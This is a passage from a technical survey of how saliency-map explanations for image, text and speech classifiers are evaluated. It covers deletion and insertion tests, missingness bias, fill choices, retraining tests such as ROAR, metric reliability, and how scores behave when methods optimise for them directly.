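Picard and colleagues measured the distance between the network's internal representation of each altered image and that of the nearest training image. A large distance indicates an out-of-distribution input. About 80% of the insertion score came from such inputs, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

One proposed explanation for the stable ranking is that every insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, which is unlike anything in the training data. On this account, the maps that score best are those that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, and these tend to be the same maps whatever the fill. The stable ranking would then mostly reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other possible causes.

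The 80% figure depends on the cutoff chosen between familiar and strange, since the distance is continuous. Part of the contrast also comes from the shape of the curves. In the four-second clip, 79% of the area under map A's deletion curve comes from the first two removals, while at least half of the clip is still intact. Map A's insertion test starts from silence and reaches 80% of its area only at the fourth and last step.

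Strange images can have a large effect on the deletion score while contributing very little of its area. Area accumulates only while the output is high. If a black patch lowers the output for the correct class simply because the image looks odd, less area accumulates and the map gets a better deletion score.

On bird photographs, Gomez and colleagues found that ResNet50's representations were already far from those of normal images when black covered 40% of the picture. Blurring shifted the representations less. They judged this from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, but the nearest-neighbor measurements support this finding.

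### Missingness bias

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found that a common argument for why strange inputs matter is incomplete. The argument is that the output might have fallen because the input looked odd and not because information was lost. But for one trained model the cause is clear, because the output changed when the fill replaced some parts of the input.

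Their own argument is that if the training data contained nothing like the fill, the model's response to it depends heavily on the random starting weights and on settings the developer chose for other reasons. People who read a score, however, expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and the test replaces each word with a mask token that never appeared in training. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which the training data did little to determine.

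Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and demonstrated it in images. When they blacked out a random half of the 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The black squares apparently acted as evidence for objects with a grid pattern. With a quarter of the image missing, the predictions already had little to do with the original object, and they changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

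Jain and colleagues then checked whether a deletion-type test could tell good maps from bad ones. They used LIME, a method that switches regions of an image on and off and fits a simple model to the results. The test removed the top-ranked patches according to four maps:

- the map made for the network under test;
- a map made for a copy of the network trained from a different random start;
- a map made for a different kind of network;
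- a random map.

On ResNet-50, all four maps, including the random one, changed the predictions at about the same rate. This suggests that the black patches themselves had more effect than the loss of what they covered. LIME also relies on blacked-out images, so its maps for this network may have been poor.

### Removing information without making the image strange

A good fill should remove the information in a region and keep the image similar to the training images. Picard and colleagues measured the first property by how far the average logits fell as the fill covered more of the image, and the second by the nearest-neighbor distance. None of the existing fills did well on both. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

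*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight coloring schemes and found that filling each segment with its own average color hid less from the classifier than filling every segment with the same color, whichever color was used. It hid even less as the segments became smaller. This makes sense because the filled image resembles a mosaic of the original, and with one-pixel segments it would be identical to the original.

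Plain fills aren't neutral either, because a region that looks empty to a person can still be evidence for a class. Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50V2 images consisting only of fill, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

The trade-off may be partly a product of the measurements. An unfamiliar image can lower the logits for reasons other than missing information, so the two properties aren't fully independent. But the mosaic result doesn't depend on the nearest-neighbor measure and shows directly that a fill that stays close to the image can leave much of the information in place.

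### Generative infilling

One apparent solution is to have an image generator paint a realistic background into the gap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used an early, simple version, filling removed pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artifacts. Blücher and colleagues tested a modern diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. When they removed regions in random order, the original class kept a higher probability with this fill than with any other they tried, which they take as a sign of reliability. The results also closely matched those from dropping the same patches from a vision transformer, as did the network's internal activations. This is good evidence that the painted regions don't confuse the network.

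But a high probability after random removal can also mean that the information is still there. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a husky on snow and a model that relies only on the snow. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it first. The generator then fills the gap based on what remains, which puts snow back in. The output stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. When the test later removes the dog, the generator may replace it with more snow, which adds evidence for the model's answer.

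In another example, one map selects scattered pixels and the other selects coherent regions, yet the generator restores nearly the same picture for both. The two maps would get similar deletion scores even though they mark very different pixels as important.

These examples don't show how often infilling fails. The husky problem is most serious for models that use the background, but finding such models is one of the main reasons to make saliency maps. Infilling measures how much the output depends on information that the generator can't recover from the rest of the image. That is reasonable to measure, but it isn't the same as which parts of the image the model used. Infilling also makes the score depend on the generator, whose guesses are hard to separate from the behavior of the model being explained.

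### A fill image for each model

Picard and colleagues conclude that the fill should depend on the model but not on the image. A result from Blücher and colleagues supports the dependence on the model. They compared how two networks with the same ResNet50 design responded to patches of average color. One quickly lost confidence in the correct class, while the other, whose training included heavily altered images, stayed confident.

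The proposed remedy is to search for an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the network's final one:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\left\|f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of frequencies into an image. The search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$. The strengths $r$ stay fixed at their average over the dataset, which keeps the image somewhat natural. If the search succeeds completely, the logits come only from constants in the last layer. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. This fill achieved a better trade-off than existing fills.

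Part of that success follows from the definition. An image with almost no activity before the last layer will have small logits, and its distance to the training data can't be much larger than the size of the smallest training representation. Scoring better on the two measures also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of maps is more accurate. The search may stop at a poor solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. During most of the test, the network also receives only pieces of the fill image alongside parts of a photograph, and those pieces may not be neutral even if the whole image is.

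### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Blücher and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary fills and combining the two scores. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is

$$\text{SRG}=\text{Insertion}-\text{Deletion}$$

with the same fill in both tests. Higher is better, and a random order scores zero on average. In the four-second clip, map A scores 0.59 − 0.30 = 0.29 and map B scores −0.29.

If the random-order control gives an area of $R$, a map can improve on it by at most $R$ in deletion and $1-R$ in insertion. A harsh fill makes $R$ small, which leaves deletion little room to separate good maps from bad ones. A gentle fill makes $R$ large, which limits insertion in the same way. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels $R$, so the largest possible improvement over the control is always 1.

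In their experiment, the 40 removal rules gave only seven different SRG rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighboring, low-ranked methods. The variance of one method's result across the rules was 0.0005 under SRG, compared with 0.011 for deletion and 0.013 for insertion. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) had already used the same subtraction in *Poly-CAM*, and they warned that both tests create unnatural images and can't replace looking at the maps. But judging maps by eye brings back the problem of plausibility, since a map can look right without reflecting what the model used.

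Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 12 methods and 10 fills and found it as unstable as the separate scores. They suggest the results differ because Blücher and colleagues didn't include fills that remove information thoroughly. The number of methods may also matter, since a longer list has more places where the order can change. Subtraction doesn't always remove the dependence on the fill. For example, in the two-part linear model from the previous section, the order that removes the second part first has an SRG of +0.5 with a fill of 0 and −0.5 with a fill of −1.

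### Making removal familiar to the model

Defenders of removal tests can cite results from models that can handle missing input. A vision transformer can process an image with some of its patches left out, so no fill value is needed. When Jain and colleagues repeated the four-map comparison this way, removing patches according to the network's own map changed the predictions fastest, followed by the map from its retrained copy. The map from the other kind of network and the random map had little effect. A useful test should rank a model's own map above that of a near-identical copy, and this one did.

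ResNet-50 also improved after retraining on images with half of the patches blacked out. Its four maps became distinguishable, and ResNet-50's own map ranked first. Hase and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy for text, in which the training data also includes a copy of each example with most of its words replaced and the same label. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. However, retraining produces a different model from the one originally meant to be explained.

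In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the network's outputs without changing the network itself. They multiply the logits by a matrix and add a constant to each class, choosing both so that masked inputs tend to get the same label as the intact input. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did, while changing the fill gave inconsistent results. Their measure of bias compares only how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. A model that guessed at random in the right proportions would have no bias by this measure, so a low value doesn't guarantee sensible predictions for individual inputs. Sridhar and colleagues also report better sufficiency scores on brain scans, which is more direct evidence.

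Another approach is to remove only a little at a time. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tuned networks on ImageNet with one random patch missing from half of the images. They then removed each patch separately and compared the drops in the class logit with the map:

$$\text{IDSDS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(a_n,\delta_n)$$

For image $n$, $a_n$ lists the map's total value in each patch and $\delta_n$ lists the drops. Their rank correlation, $r$, is 1 when both lists rank the patches in the same order. The name stands for in-domain single-deletion score. The test removes at most one patch from an image, so every image it uses resembles the fine-tuning data.

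Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9% on intact images and from 41.9% to 54.0% on images with the most damaging patch removed, so some of the original damage came from unfamiliarity with the fill. Hesse and colleagues compared 23 methods in this way, and the rankings were similar with 16 and 64 patches. Because the test stays so close to the intact image, it misses redundant evidence, as single-segment occlusion did in the "fire" example, and gives no credit to a map for correctly highlighting both copies.

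## Repeatability, agreement between metrics, and optimising for the score

Besides changing the fill value, researchers can check a deletion or insertion score for reliability and validity, as psychologists do with their tests. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results under similar conditions, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. It makes sense to check reliability first, because an unreliable score can't be valid. For saliency scores, reliability is also easier to check, because testing validity directly requires knowing which parts of the input the model used.

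### Agreement between images and between scores

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) borrowed several reliability tests from psychology. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and made saliency maps with four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. They also included an edge detector, which traces outlines in the photograph without using the network.

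They computed AOPC on all 10,000 test images, removing up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the image, with either the average color or random colors as the fill. Another score removed 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time and correlated the drops with the map's values. To see whether different images gave the same ranking of methods, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

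Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. With two methods and many images, if the better method wins on a share $p$ of the images, then $\alpha=(2p-1)^2$. An alpha of 0.13 means the better method wins on 68% of images. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, which means it wins on fewer than 90%.

| Score, without the edge detector | Alpha, average color | Alpha, random colors |
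|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single-pixel drops | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48. Agreement also rose with the number of pixels removed, so complete deletion might increase it further.

A method's average score can still be reliable. A method that wins on 68% of images will win on most images in almost any sample of 100, and the averages in this experiment had very narrow confidence intervals. But the average doesn't reliably predict which method gives the better map for a particular image. Low agreement doesn't prove that the score is faulty, since different methods may really be better on different images.

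The scores also disagreed with each other. With average color as the fill, gradient times input ranked first when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, but last when the least relevant pixels were replaced first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least relevant pixels were replaced first. Maps that follow edges give low values to large areas of plain color, and replacing those areas has little effect on the network. Filling an edge with the average color also lowers its contrast without removing it, which hurts the same maps when the most relevant pixels are replaced first.

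A large drop is good in the first order and bad in the second, so if both scores measured map quality, the drops should be negatively correlated across images. The correlation was positive for all five kinds of map, from 0.11 to 0.77, probably because some predictions collapse easily whichever pixels are removed. Both scores would then partly measure how fragile the prediction is. The experiment covers one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as a general result.

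### Random controls

Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random pixel orders under the same removal rule as a control and subtracted their average. Other researchers divide by the random result instead, which can change which map ranks higher. Suppose one map has a deletion score of 0.30 on an input where random orders average 0.50, and another scores 0.10 on an input where they average 0.20. The first map improves on random by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, so the first looks better. As fractions of the random score, they get 0.60 and 0.50, so the second looks better because its fraction is lower.

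Neither subtraction nor division changes which of two maps of the same input scores better. Division can change the order of the methods' averages, but subtraction can't, because it lowers every method's score on a given input by the same amount.

In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) used deletion and insertion to compare six gradient-based methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They removed or restored pixels in steps of 5%, up to 45%, with the average color as the fill, and recorded the network's accuracy. GradCAM, which builds its map from the activity in one layer of the network, was the only method that did worse than random on deletion and the only one that did better than random on insertion. On three networks, the deletion and insertion rankings of the six methods were close to opposite, with rank correlations of −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71.

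Normalising therefore doesn't make the two tests agree, and the random-order control may be part of the cause. A random order scatters gaps over the whole image, while a smooth map removes connected areas. If scattered gaps lower the network's class score more, a smooth map will do worse than random on deletion and better on insertion, partly because of its shape. A control that moved the same shape to a random place would separate the effect of shape from the effect of location.

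Beating a random order is also a weak test. The edge detector doesn't use the network at all, yet it had the best least-relevant-first scores in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. A map can score well by marking what matters in most photographs, even if it reveals nothing specific about the network.

### Reliability without validity

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same agreement test to scores that don't remove anything. They joined four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of the saliency fell on those two. Their precision score is the share of positive saliency that falls there. For eight methods, its alpha depended on the network and on how easily the classes can be told apart:

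| Photographs in the mosaic | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Some of these values are well above those for AOPC, so unstable rankings aren't inevitable. But rankings can also agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations. Another of their scores, sensitivity, divides the positive saliency on the correct photographs by all the saliency there, positive and negative. On ResNet50 its alpha for the mountain dogs was 0.98, although the methods did poorly at separating the two breeds. The alpha is probably this high because some methods produce hardly any negative values, so they score close to 1 wherever their saliency falls. The ranking would then reflect the balance of positive and negative values in each method's maps. Fresz and colleagues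 also note that a map marking a single pixel could get a perfect score without being useful as an explanation.

### Speech maps from retrained models

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested the reliability of the maps themselves, not of deletion or insertion scores. They started from wav2vec2, a speech model that takes a raw waveform, and trained nine copies for each task with different random seeds. The tasks were:

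- identifying the speaker's gender, and identifying the speaker, on 12,040 recordings of 40 people;
- classifying the intent of a spoken command, with separate outputs for the action, the object and the location.

Every task reached an accuracy of at least 99%, and the copies almost always gave the same answers. Shen and colleagues therefore assume that the copies rely on similar parts of a recording, so that a reliable method should produce similar maps for all nine. Their measure, inter-seed agreement, is the overlap between the top 20% of two maps:

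$$\text{ISA}_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i^{(n)}\cap T_j^{(n)}|}{|T_i^{(n)}|}$$

Here $T_i^{(n)}$ is the set of top-ranked parts in the map of recording $n$ for copy $i$. Nine copies give 36 pairs. The control shuffles each map's values, which gives an overlap of about 0.2 when a map has many parts.

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Method | Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, feature ablation (a form of occlusion) |
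| Input type | Waveform, spectrogram, output of the model's first block of layers |
| Grouping after making the map | None, 20-millisecond frames, words |
| Timespan silenced while making the map | 10 milliseconds of waveform, whole words |

Without grouping, the median agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations. The main exception was integrated gradients applied to the output of the first layers for gender, which had a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread. LIME's agreement was often barely above that of the shuffled control. The method generally affected agreement more than the input type did. Grouping the values into words afterwards didn't help, and no combination exceeded 0.6 on the intent tasks.

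Silencing whole words gave much higher agreement on the intent tasks, although less for location than for action and object. It also reduced the differences between input types. For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and input type was consistently reliable.

The likely explanation is that a 10-millisecond span has very little effect by itself, because its neighbors contain almost the same information. The measured changes are therefore small and noisy, and averaging them over a word doesn't measure the effect of removing the whole word. A command usually depends on a few specific words, so silencing one of them has a clear effect. Cues to a speaker's gender or identity run through the whole recording, so no single word is decisive. Having fewer parts to rank can't explain the improvement, since the maps grouped into words also had one value per word.

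The main uncertainty is whether all nine copies use the same evidence, as assumed. When cues are redundant, two equally accurate copies could rely on different ones, so two different maps could both be correct. On hard recordings, where at least one copy made an error, the copies' agreement was only 0.36 for gender and 0.68 for speaker identity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. High agreement between maps wouldn't prove that they are valid, because a method that always marked the loudest frames would produce the same map for all nine copies.

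### Different claims or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues argue that scores that disagree are mostly testing different claims, though it is also possible that at least one of them measures badly. Highlighting a set of words can mean that the prediction depends on them, which AOPC and comprehensiveness test, or that they are enough to produce it, which insertion and sufficiency test. A map's values can also serve as predictions of how much the output will change. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published criteria by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the map's favor, and how to combine the results.

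Their example has four parts, and zero replaces any part that is removed. The intact output is 20, and removing only part 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Keeping only parts 1 and 2 gives an output of 1, parts 2 and 3 give 7, parts 3 and 4 give 6, and parts 1 and 4 give 5. Keeping any single part gives 0. Infidelity is the average squared difference between a map's value for a part and the drop in output when only that part is removed. The last two columns show the results of the usual area formulas for the same model.

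| Order of parts in the map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 6.00 | 7.50 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 7.25 | 8.25 |

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different map first. Deletion and insertion rank the three maps in opposite orders. Every output is known exactly, so measurement error can't be the cause of these disagreements.

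The experiments only partly fit this view. Random error shrinks with averaging, but the reversals that Tomsett and colleagues and Nielsen and colleagues found remained after averaging over thousands of images. However, averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every image in the same way, such as a fill that leaves edges visible. When Tomsett and colleagues kept the removal order and changed only the fill, the two sets of scores had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77, and the best method changed. This looks more like measurement error, because researchers who use different fills usually mean to test the same claim. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the effect of the fill counts as measurement error.

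One of their arguments is that their framework reproduces each criterion exactly, so the criteria must define different quantities. This is weak because two badly calibrated thermometers also define different quantities in that sense, yet people use both to measure temperature. The stronger argument is that nobody can check a map's accuracy before deciding what the map is supposed to show. The four-part example shows that different choices about this are enough to cause disagreement, but not how much of the disagreement in practice they explain.

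Shanklin and colleagues suggest choosing the criterion by the explanation's purpose. In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice listing two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, which an applicant looking for an error would want to know. The purpose doesn't always settle the choice. If either of two factors were enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, so a test of single corrections would give neither factor any credit.

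### Maps made in the same way as the test

A saliency method can have an advantage if it produces its maps in much the same way that the test scores them. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) describe HiPe, which covers large overlapping regions of an image, keeps the ones that lower the model's output most when covered, and repeats this with smaller regions inside them. Among nine methods, HiPe had the highest insertion score on one set of photographs, at 0.68, and tied for the highest on another, at 0.67. Cooper and colleagues write that they expected this because HiPe perturbs the input in a way comparable to the test.

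On deletion, however, HiPe came seventh and sixth. One possible reason is that it fills each region with its average color, which resembles the blur in the insertion test more than the zeros in the deletion test. If so, the advantage depends on using a fill similar to the test's, not just on removing regions.

The same circularity can affect tests that remove nothing. Nielsen and colleagues proposed replacing deletion and insertion with a test that repeatedly adds a small multiple of the map to the image and measures the fall in accuracy. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. But for very small steps of a given size, the gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest, so maps based on it have an advantage in this test.

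### Optimising the scores directly

A more direct approach is to search for the map with the best score. Hase and colleagues did this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2021, searching for a separate set of parts at each size. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search, which builds a solution step by step, keeping several of the best partial solutions each time. Beam search beat every other method on both scores, and keeping more than ten partial solutions added little. The paper argues that if these scores are the measure of quality, there is no reason not to use the search as the explanation method.

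Møller and colleagues optimise the areas under the insertion and deletion curves with a method called Ra-NEM. It trains a second network that reads the internal activity of the unchanged classifier and produces a map. Each training step draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the classifier's original answer:

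$$\text{loss}=-f\big(x_{\text{top }k}\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{top }k}$ is the image with only those $k$ pixels kept. Because every $k$ is equally likely, lowering the average loss raises the average height of the insertion curve, which is the area under it. The choice to keep or remove a pixel has no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth approximation when it calculates the adjustments. It also adds random noise to the ranking so that training covers different orders.

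Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others. Each score below is the insertion score minus the deletion score, with a blurred baseline for insertion and a baseline of zeros for deletion.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier method of the same family) |
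| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Its leads on ResNet50 and the vision transformer didn't reach the paper's significance level of $p<0.001$. Five repeated training runs on ResNet50 gave scores from 0.581 to 0.602, all above RISE's score. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes does worse because its second network predicts the map in one pass, without testing the classifier's response to that image, and so can mark the wrong area. The single pass also makes it fast, averaging about four milliseconds per map.

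### Whether a winning map is faithful

If faithfulness means that a map correctly orders the effects of removal, the map with the best score is the most faithful one under the removal rule used. Optimising for the score is then no more suspect than solving any other well-defined problem, and anyone who rejects the winning map must explain what else faithfulness requires. The results for ConvNeXt give this argument some support. A version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the test with blur and zeros, against 0.468 for the version trained with all three fills, so the ranking carried over to fills not used in training.

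The opposite answer treats the score as a proxy for what the classifier used on the intact input. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Even if a score tracks explanation quality among methods that weren't designed to raise it, it may not do so among methods that were, because those can also raise the score without improving the explanation.

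In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) altered a text model so that its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores rose greatly, while its predictions and explanations on ordinary inputs stayed the same. They could do this because the scores depend on how the model responds to the selected words alone and to the text without those words. Both look unlike ordinary text, so a model can respond to them differently without changing its behaviour on anything else.

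Ra-NEM's maps could benefit from unfamiliar inputs in another way. Møller and colleagues show that Ra-NEM often marks an object's outline, such as the edge of a hammerhead, and leaves out most of the inside. These maps would get high insertion scores if the classifier recognizes hammers by their outline. But they would also get high scores if an outline on an empty background is especially efficient at triggering the answer "hammer", which may be true even if the classifier relies on other features in the full photograph.

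Ra-NEM passed several other checks, but these don't settle whether its maps show what the classifier used. It needed to blacken only 16.8% of the image to change ResNet50's answer, against 24.2% for RISE, but this is nearly the same test as deletion. Its maps changed little when the input received slight noise, which measures their stability rather than their accuracy. They changed greatly when the classifier's weights were randomised, but Møller and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the second network receives only the classifier's internal activity. A top-scoring map is therefore good evidence about how the classifier responds to images with missing pixels. Establishing whether it also shows what the classifier used in the intact photograph requires a test that the training didn't optimise, ideally on a model for which the important parts are already known.

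## Retraining tests and synthetic sequences with known answers

The tests described so far score a map by how one trained model responds to altered inputs. Two other kinds of test use a reference outside that model. Retraining tests train a new model on the altered inputs, so its training data includes the gaps. Synthetic tests use artificial data in which researchers placed the evidence, so they know which parts a good map should highlight.

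### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

1. Train a model and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, overwrite a fixed fraction of the pixels with the average color, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
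4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times, and repeat the whole test for fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

A map is judged better when the retrained model is less accurate, because lower accuracy means the removed pixels held information that the model couldn't get from the remaining ones. Comparing 18 methods this way took Hooker and colleagues 450 training runs per dataset.

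Their random control shows why they thought retraining was necessary. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) all did worse than a random order on ImageNet and on photographs of food and birds. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, both did far better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat random.

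### Information in the data or evidence the model used

The main objection to retraining tests is that a retrained model may use different evidence from the original. Suppose each recording contains the word "fire" twice, a detector relies only on the first, and a map correctly marks it. After the test removes the first "fire" from every recording, a new detector can learn to use the second and lose no accuracy, so the correct map gets the worst possible score.

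In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind ROAR formally. If $N$ is the set of all input features, $S$ the set that the map ranks highest, and $y$ the correct label, a good map should give

$$I(N\setminus S;\,y)\approx 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the remaining features reveal about the label. But a model can be accurate without using all the available evidence. A map that accurately describes such a model will leave useful features behind.

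Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. When inputs are redundant, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly at some larger fraction, once the last copy of the information is gone. In the "fire" example, that happens only when the test removes the second copy, which a correct map need not rank highly.

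Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two questions with a test on artificial data. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but held until 75% of the features were gone when the model was retrained. They conclude that ROAR correctly identified the ranking as bad.

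However, all 16 features in this dataset share a source of random noise. A linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the informative ones. The original model therefore uses the uninformative features, and its accuracy falls without them because it can no longer subtract the noise. ROAR correctly shows that these features carry no information about the label by themselves, and deletion correctly shows that this model depends on them.

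A map can also get a good ROAR score without reflecting the model at all. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small example. An input has two parts, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first part. A map that always ranks the first part highest, whatever the model does, gets a perfect score, because a new model trained without that part can only guess.

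They then tested how the shape of the removed area affects the score, using two random patterns that did not depend on the model. With half of each bird photograph removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% if they formed one random rectangle. With 90% removed, accuracy was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for a rectangle.

Song and colleagues also smoothed existing maps without consulting the model or the image. A Gaussian blur improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant designed to leak less information through the shape of the gaps. Some of these gains may be genuine, because smoothing can improve a map's ranking by removing noise, even though it can't add information about the model. But the rectangles show that shape alone can have a large effect. Shape may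 partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

### Positive and negative evidence

Many maps give negative values to parts that count against the model's answer. This causes a problem for ROAR that Cai and colleagues call the Sign issue. For example, engine noise might occur in both car and truck recordings but be stronger evidence for trucks. It gets a positive value in truck recordings and a negative one in car recordings, so removing the highest-ranked parts deletes it from the truck recordings and leaves it in the car recordings. A new model can then identify cars by their engine noise more reliably than before, and accuracy stays high even if every map is correct.

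Ranking parts by absolute value avoids this leak, but redundant evidence remains a problem. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to *keep* the highest-ranked parts, remove the rest and measure how much accuracy remains. To stay closer to the original model, they also propose retraining only its final layer. With 10% of the training data and 10% of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the earlier layers stay frozen, the model can't learn to extract evidence it previously didn't use.

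On three small image datasets, integrated gradients did best in the keep tests, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory. They treat this agreement as support for the tests, which is partly circular because the tests are meant to check such expectations. Integrated gradients also has an advantage because it measures importance relative to the same fill value that the tests use. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, its results were nearly indistinguishable from random. Keep tests may also separate methods poorly. Hooker and colleagues tried one and found only a narrow range of accuracies, which isn't surprising when keeping a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy.

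A different problem arises when a test removes positive and negative contributions together, because they can cancel. Suppose a model's output is 0.60, two time points contribute +0.30 and −0.30, and two others contribute +0.05 each. Removing the two strong points in turn takes the output to 0.30 and then back to 0.60. Removing the two weak ones takes it to 0.55 and then 0.50. If the test compares only the first and last outputs, the measured change is 0 for the strong points and 0.10 for the weak ones.

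In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) address this by adding up the change at every step. Their cumulative prediction difference is

$$\text{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left\|F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\right\|_1$$

where $F$ gives the probabilities of all the classes and $x_k$ is the input after removing the $k$ points with the largest absolute values. Applied to the single output in the example, the same sum gives 0.60 for the strong points and 0.10 for the weak ones.

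The comparison of the two kinds of measure used a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. The first column gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after 10% of the points were removed.

| Map | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD, 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed value | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute value | 0.974 | 0.342 |
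| Extrmask, a method for time series | 0.930 | 0.204 |

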